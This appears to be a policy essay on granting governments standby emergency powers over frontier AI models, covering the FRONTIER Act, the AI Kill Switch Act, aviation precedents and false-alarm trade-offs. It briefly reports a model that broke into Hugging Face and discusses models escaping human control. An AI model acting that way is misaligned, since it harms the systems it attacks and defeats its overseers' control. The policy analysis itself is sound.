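In both cases, the first governments to act were those where an official already had the power to cut off a service and wanted to use it. The number of veto players is a poor predictor of which governments acted first. Britain has the fewest of the Western governments compared here, yet it took no binding decision on X in more than nine months and did nothing about DeepSeek. Italy has a coalition government and belongs to the EU, which has three veto players of its own, but it restricted two chatbots in two years.

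Existing powers do not explain everything either. Many countries could have blocked Grok under their own obscenity or telecommunications laws, but most did not. The European Commission could have ordered emergency measures against X but chose to investigate. Indonesia and Malaysia already blocked pornography routinely, so blocking Grok was an ordinary decision for them, though it would have been extraordinary in Britain or Germany.

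Veto players matter more once a government needs a new rule. Malaysia's block lasted 12 days and applied to one product. The EU's ban applies to every company that offers such a system in 27 countries, and repealing it would require the agreement of the Commission, Parliament and Council. The ban took 335 days to take effect, and would probably have taken far longer without the Omnibus. A rule like the EU's is more useful against an AI danger that lasts beyond a few weeks, but the number of people who must agree to it affects how quickly it can be made.

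Governments also find it easier to restrict foreign companies. Grok and DeepSeek were foreign to every country that blocked or restricted them early. China promoted DeepSeek. American officials barred DeepSeek from their devices, but on 12 January 2026, two days after Indonesia blocked Grok, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would bring Grok onto its own networks. The main exception is California, whose attorney general acted against a company based in the state.

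But a foreign developer may have a powerful government behind it. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for other breaches of the Digital Services Act. Later that month the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country. The Commission had to weigh the risk of further retaliation when it considered what to do about Grok a few weeks later. Indonesia had less at stake, since few of its businesses depended on Grok.

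Blocking a leading American model would cost Europe far more, because thousands of companies have built products on these models. It would also achieve less, because cutting off a chatbot protects people from what it shows them, but an attacker in another country could still use a blocked model to break into a European hospital. Only a developer's home government can easily reach its training runs, staff and weights, and for most frontier developers that is the United States or China. The American export letter to Anthropic in June 2026 cut off the company's users in Europe and Asia too.

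## Can the power to act be granted before the event?

A standby power is a legal power that legislators grant before an event for an official to use afterwards. The House, the Senate and the president are still veto players, because they all have to agree on the law that creates the power. But they can do this in an ordinary month, perhaps years before anyone needs the power, and when the event comes one official decides whether to use it. If Congress is divided after the official restricts a dangerous product, the restriction stays in place, whereas without the standby power a divided Congress would leave the product unrestricted.

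The EU's AI Act contains standby powers over AI models, but they are new. Aviation regulators have used theirs for decades.

### The grounding of the 737 MAX

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Another 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia the previous October, killing 189. On the morning of 11 March, China's aviation regulator ordered Chinese airlines, which had nearly 100 of the planes, to stop flying them by 6 pm. The EU's regulator grounded the plane on 12 March, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did so on 13 March.

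These regulators could all act without a new law. In the United States, Congress had granted this power in 1958, two years after a collision over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people. The head of the FAA can issue an order immediately, without notice, when an emergency threatens air safety. An airline can challenge the order in a federal appeals court, but has to obey it unless the court suspends it.

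The regulators had similar powers but reached different decisions on 11 March. Chinese officials acted because both planes were nearly new and both crashed soon after take-off. The FAA wanted data linking the crashes. On 12 March its acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the agency's review gave no basis for a grounding. He changed his mind a day later, when refined satellite tracking and evidence from the crash site showed that the two planes had behaved alike.

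The regulators also had different interests. The FAA had certified the plane as safe and had let Boeing's employees do much of the checking, so a grounding would cast doubt on its own work. Boeing's chief executive phoned President Trump on 12 March to vouch for the plane. China had no manufacturer to protect and was in a trade dispute with the United States. No one can say how much of the two-day difference came from caution about evidence and how much from these pressures.

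The FAA took much longer to ground the planes, 135 days, if the count starts at the Indonesian crash, which was the warning event. Within nine days of that crash it had told pilots how to respond to the fault, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. An FAA analysis from late 2018 estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had the power to act and a reason to use it, but it judged the risk acceptable for a few months.

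### Emergency orders for AI models

The most detailed proposal for a standby power over AI is section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, before any technical assessment. A final order would need a written finding with its factual basis, and the department would first have to apply any testing methods it had published that bear on the danger.

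The definition of "imminent" is broader than the word's ordinary meaning. It covers a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. On a literal reading, the secretary would have to show that the risk exists now, not that the harm is about to happen. A worrying test result could therefore be enough, though it would not be under California's or Britain's emergency law. Developers would argue for a narrower reading.

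An order would also cover anyone's modified versions of the restricted model and later models trained largely on its outputs. The order must state the conditions for lifting it and, if a repair would remove the danger, describe the repair. The developer can get a hearing at which the secretary has to justify the order with adequate evidence. After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Filing the lawsuit doesn't suspend the order.

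According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article on a risk management website, a November revision of the bill would add an Office of AI Security, introduce penalties for near misses and guarantee outside verifiers access inside the companies. These changes would give the secretary more evidence to act on.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the department could order companies to shut down or slow models it considered too dangerous. The department would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according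 to Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

The bill would also require developers to build the means to obey orders. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, a covered company would have to be able to stop a model running, cut off its users and shut it down completely. The Next Web reports that fines would reach $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and $20 million a day for defying an order to use one. In June, Anthropic could not cut off foreigners without also cutting off other users, which shows why developers need to build such controls.

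On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a third bill, the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Jacobs describes a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The sponsors promised due process, but their announcement did not specify who would decide, the evidence needed or the time allowed. They were still asking experts to advise on the legal text. Bureau of AI calls phrases like "serious and immediate danger" "standards of judgment, not measurements", and warns that an official would have to interpret them under pressure.

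### Duties that start at a measured level

Another design leaves less to the official's judgment. Agencies decide in advance which test results count as dangerous and what a developer must do at each level, and those duties take effect when a test produces such a result. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes this for the United States. The government's standards agency, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write a common scale of AI hazards within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs already work this way, with stricter precautions at each higher biosafety level. Independent examiners inside the companies would check that developers applied the right safeguards.

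A capability jump would then trigger stricter duties without a new decision by Congress or the president. But the agencies can set levels only for dangers they have thought of, and the White House's August testing framework had not accounted for escaping agents.

Test-based duties also depend on the tester finishing in time. OpenAI's June blueprint proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, evaluate every frontier model before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the office missed its deadline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that this requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. It adds that with roughly five frontier companies, government testers could be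 faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones.

### Draft bills and emergency plans

Legislators can also prepare a bill and pass it only if they need it. In 2011 the British government let the maximum period for holding terrorism suspects without charge fall from 28 days to 14, and published draft bills to restore the 28 days in an emergency. A committee of MPs and peers objected that Parliament might be in recess or dissolved when the police needed the extra time, and that debating a live case could prejudice the trial. In 2012 Parliament gave the home secretary a standby power to restore the 28 days by order while Parliament was dissolved and could not pass the draft bills.

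Drafting a bill in advance saves time after the event, but every veto player still has to agree to it then. Agreement may take a day in Britain, but in the United States it takes far longer than drafting, so a prepared text helps much less there.

Plans are easier to make than either, but they bind nobody. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how well the US government could detect and respond to three emergencies: a model that escapes human control, a foreign theft of a model's weights, and users who get round a public model's safeguards to make a biological weapon. After Mythos Preview, Rosen and Covino's *After Mythos* urged officials to plan for more than hacking, since biological dangers were likely to follow. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) noted that, two days before the June order, Anthropic's Dario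 Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing. With a plan, officials could have known whom to consult that afternoon, but they would still have had no better statute than export law.

| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | How soon | Who checks the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Commerce secretary | A preliminary judgement, then a written finding | Immediately if the danger is urgent | A departmental hearing, then a federal court |
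| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Its own judgement that a model is too dangerous | Companies report incidents within 15 days | Commerce and the intelligence director, as advisers |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Not named in the announcement | "Serious and immediate danger" | No deadline announced | Due process promised |
| Senate draft, September | The government, with the extent of its power unsettled | A judgement that a model is unsafe | Before release | A federal court |
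| Hazard levels | Federal agencies, in advance | Test results | Levels published within six months | Independent examiners |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer, after CAISI's tests | CAISI's results | By a deadline | CAISI, which cannot block a release |
| Draft bill kept ready | Congress and the president | Whatever persuades them | Weeks at best | The courts |

### One jump, day by day

Suppose Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act with section 8 unchanged, and a developer finished a model that could break into power grid control systems without human help. According to Lori Trahan's office, the developer's licensed outside verifier would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours of finding it. That period counts as disclosure time, so day 0 is the day the referral arrives.

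| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The verifier's referral reaches the secretary |
| 1 | The secretary serves a provisional order barring release and all internal use except safety tests |
| 4 | Deadline for sending Congress the order and the reasons for it |
| 11 | The developer requests a hearing, on the last day allowed |
| 41 | Deadline for deciding the hearing |
| 44 | The secretary issues and publishes a final order |
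| 45 | The developer sues |
| 55 | Deadline for the court to set a timetable |
| 60 | The developer repairs the model and applies to have the order lifted |
| 74 | Deadline for the secretary's answer |
| 134 | The final order expires, unless the secretary has renewed or lifted it |

The developer would be under a binding duty on day 1, so all three measures of response time would be one day. The tightest deadline comes after the hearing decision, when the secretary has five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses on day 46. The department therefore has about six weeks to test a model it may never have seen.

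A fresh bill would be slower even if almost nothing went wrong. If sponsors introduced an agreed text on day 1 and had 60 firm votes in the Senate, the waiting periods would let the president sign it on about day 22. The secretary could then issue an order on day 23, about as fast as the bank rescue of 2008. At Congress's 2026 pace, there would be no order at all. The June draft took about seven weeks to become a bill, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. LegiScan records that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July and had not reached the floor 135 days later.

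The 22 days matter most if the developer might publish the model's weights, because nobody could recall them afterward. An order on day 1 could stop the release, but a law passed on day 22 might come too late.

The standby power would fail if the danger came from a smaller model, because the bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A new official, the under secretary for AI security, could raise that threshold but not lower it. If a developer found a way to get the same hacking ability from a tenth of the computing power, the secretary could not order anything under section 8, and the response would again have to wait for Congress. In Europe, the Commission can avoid this problem because the AI Act lets it designate a smaller model individually.

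### Wrong alarms and missed dangers

If officials can use a power within a day, they can also use it by mistake. Hendrix reports in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* that Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter in which cybersecurity leaders asked the administration to reverse the June export letter. Hendrix also describes alarm in foreign capitals about relying on American AI that the US government might cut off case by case. That alarm continues after the government lifts the order.

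False alarms can outnumber real ones even when a test is fairly accurate. Suppose developers release 20 frontier models a year, one of which is dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. On average it would flag 0.9 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones a year, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. If officials acted only when a second, independent test of the same accuracy also flagged the model, 81 per cent of the models they acted on would be dangerous, but they would miss 19 per cent of dangerous models instead of 10.

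Under Section 8, the secretary can limit this trade-off by acting on the first test, then taking a few weeks to run the second before deciding on a final order. In this example, a safe model would still be off the market for up to 45 days about twice a year.

The example assumes that a working test exists. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that the tests AI safety needs don't exist yet, because nobody can say how much testing is enough to call a system safe. It proposes licensing private verifiers to draw money and talent into the science of measurement. Even fields with mature tests can miss dangers, as happened when the 737 MAX passed certification before its first crash.

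Officials who lack good tests could rely on incidents instead. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act requires developers to report incidents that have hurt nobody but lets the secretary act only on risks of mass harm. If a model stole data from one company after another, the secretary might receive ten reports and still lack the power to issue an order.

### Capture and favouritism

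Companies can weaken a standby power while Congress is writing it. Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers a draft bill that would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons (Tech Times UK, *Anthropic's AI Bill*, 2026). Critics complained that the draft would let technology firms decide how many deaths count as an emergency. A narrow trigger does not prove regulatory capture, though. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had chosen a similar one in July, and narrow triggers also reduce false alarms.

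In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked Senate leaders to make sure that the government, not the companies, set the safety standards. The coalition also asked for mandatory, independent audits. The FAA's reliance on Boeing's employees supports its concern, because a regulator that depends on a company for evidence can hesitate to act even when it has full legal power.

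The opposite danger is that an official uses the power against a company the government dislikes. Just Security reported that the Commerce Department gave no public reasons for the June letter, and that some people suspected it had singled out Anthropic because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026) describes the department's terms for lifting the controls as a surrender that officials forced on the company. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, worries that secretive national security measures could put frontier AI under the control of intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". Leicht proposes dividing the power between civilian and intelligence agencies, between the executive and Congress, and between government and outside bodies.

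Section 8 would improve on the June letter. The secretary would have to give the company reasons, tell Congress within three days and publish any final order. The secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

The secretary has to consult the under secretary for AI security but doesn't need that official's agreement. Even a rule requiring agreement would be a weak check, because the secretary appoints the under secretary. In Tsebelis's terms, the under secretary would be a veto player absorbed by the secretary.

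Another weakness is that courts could review a provisional order only on a claim that section 8 itself, or the secretary's authority, violates the Constitution. A company that accused the secretary of punishing it for its opinions would be objecting to one use of the power rather than to the power itself. Judges might decide that they can't review that complaint, and the company would then have to wait for a final order or for the provisional one to expire. Forty-five days without a product could seriously damage the company, and the secretary would not have to prove anything to a judge.

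### Rising majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), a paper about terrorism, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed making Congress vote repeatedly on whether to extend an emergency, requiring larger majorities as it went on. A president could declare an emergency alone, but only for the week or two that Congress needed to meet and vote. A simple majority could then extend it for two or three months. The next two-month extension would need 60 per cent, the one after that 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent.

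If this schedule applied to the order in the worked example, with two-month extensions, the president would need 51 Senate votes by about day 15, 60 by day 75, 70 by day 135 and 80 by day 195. At the last of these votes, 21 senators could end the order. Under Section 8, by contrast, the secretary can keep renewing a final order without asking Congress.

Ackerman's rule would suit a danger that a developer can repair within a few months, since almost nobody would want to keep the order after that. It would work less well for a model that cannot be made safe, because the developer's lobbyists would need to win over only 21 senators to get the model back on the market. Congress could prevent this by passing an ordinary law during the six months, but it might not manage to.

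Posner and Vermeule doubt that rules like this constrain anyone. In their account, legislators in a crisis know less than the executive and fear blame if they refuse, so they delegate whatever it asks for, and judges defer. They see the remaining limits as political, chiefly public opinion and the next election. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that the statutes Congress passed in the 1970s to control presidents have largely failed.

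One of these statutes, the National Emergencies Act of 1976, originally let Congress end a president's emergency by a vote of both chambers. Because of a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, that vote now also needs the president's signature. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the measure and the House could not override the veto.

South Africa has tried something close to Ackerman's plan. Its constitution requires a 60 per cent vote in the National Assembly for every extension of a state of emergency after the first. That requirement never applied to the COVID-19 response, because in March 2020 the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute that let a minister renew it month by month. The state of disaster lasted about two years.

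This supports Posner and Vermeule and suggests a remedy. An executive will choose the loosest power available, so a strict power works only if no other is available. The FRONTIER Act seems designed to prevent this choice, since it makes section 8 the only way to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, but an official could still give a different reason for the restriction.

Their argument is strongest for the first vote, on day 15, when the public is frightened and Ackerman's thresholds would have little effect. It is weaker by day 195, when the thresholds would have a large effect. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which ordinary majorities kept in force until 2020, would probably have lapsed much earlier under an 80 per cent rule.

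### Bad rules stopped on the way

Some people don't regard slowness as a fault. Alexander Hamilton defended the president's veto in *Federalist* No. 73, arguing that stopping bad laws was worth losing a few good ones. According to Lawfare, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested soon after Mythos Preview that developers should have to prove models safe before release, as drug companies do with medicines. Lawfare warned that the administration risked overreaching. Arguments inside the White House ended the proposal, which its critics can count as a benefit of veto points, but those arguments also produced the weak June order.

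The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1986) analysed this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. Suppose an official acting alone would adopt 90 per cent of good rules and 40 per cent of bad ones. If three such officials judged independently and all had to agree, they would adopt 73 per cent of good rules and only 6 per cent of bad ones.

By these numbers, veto points are worth having unless bad rules are rare or delay does great harm. However, the benefit depends on the veto players judging independently. Three veto players who belong to the same party and follow the same leader will make the same mistakes, so requiring all three approvals will filter out few more bad rules than requiring one. The calculation also leaves out time, which can matter more than filtering when a danger is moving fast.

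A law can secure part of both benefits by letting one official impose a restriction on day 1 and then requiring several veto players to approve keeping it. A good order then starts at once, and a bad one lasts a few weeks. Ackerman's plan works this way, but section 8 doesn't, because after day 1 the same secretary makes every decision except the court's.

### Would the veto players agree any sooner?

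A standby power needs the same votes as any other law, so a sceptic in Congress can block it. It might still be easier to accept than a standing rule, because it imposes no requirements until someone uses it. For example, on the earlier scale of strictness, the sceptic's ideal point is 20 in normal times and 35 after an alarming event, and the current rule is at 25. Suppose the power would let an official raise the rule to 40 in an emergency.

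If the emergency is real, the rule ends up 5 points from the sceptic's ideal instead of 10, a gain of 5. If it is a false alarm, the sceptic's ideal is still 20, and the rule is 20 points away instead of 5, a loss of 15. The sceptic will therefore agree only if at least three in four uses of the power would be justified. A milder power that raised the rule to 35 would bring a gain or loss of 10, so the sceptic would agree if at least half its uses were justified.

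With the tests described above, about a third of single-test alarms and 81 per cent of double-test alarms were right. This sceptic would reject either power if officials could act on one test, but accept either if they needed two. Better tests would therefore help to persuade Congress to grant the power and help officials to use it well. Short time limits would also help, because a false alarm that lasts two weeks does less harm than one that lasts three months.

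Members' uncertainty about which company the next emergency will involve also ought to reduce the fight over who bears the burden. But this uncertainty is small for AI, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and each can estimate its chance of receiving an order.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Within four months, members of both parties proposed the FRONTIER Act, the Kill Switch Act and the SAFE AI Act, each with an emergency power, and the Senate negotiators wanted one too. They agreed more on this power than on audits or state laws. But neither chamber had voted on any of these proposals by 5 December. Three of the four also included standing duties or preemption, which gave opponents of those parts a reason to block the whole proposal. The Kill Switch Act added the least to its emergency power, mainly incident reports and the means to shut a model down, and it moved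 no faster than the others.

President Trump might accept an emergency power more readily than standing rules, since his own commerce secretary would hold it. He would probably object to the clause making section 8 the only way to act, because it would take away the freedom he had in June. Democrats, who have watched the Pentagon try to exclude Anthropic from its contracts, worry that Trump's appointees would control the power until January 2029 if it passed in 2027. They might insist on a vote in Congress after 30 days, or on court review of provisional orders. Either change would make the power harder to abuse, but would also have to be negotiated.

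Legislatures have mostly granted standby powers in response to a recent disaster. The US Congress gave the FAA its emergency power after a midair collision over the Grand Canyon, and Britain wrote the Civil Contingencies Act after fuel protests, floods and a livestock epidemic in 2000 and 2001. In a statement, Rep. Trahan urged Congress to act "before the next major incident". The record suggests that Congress is more likely to pass such a power in the months after that incident, which would make it available for a later one.
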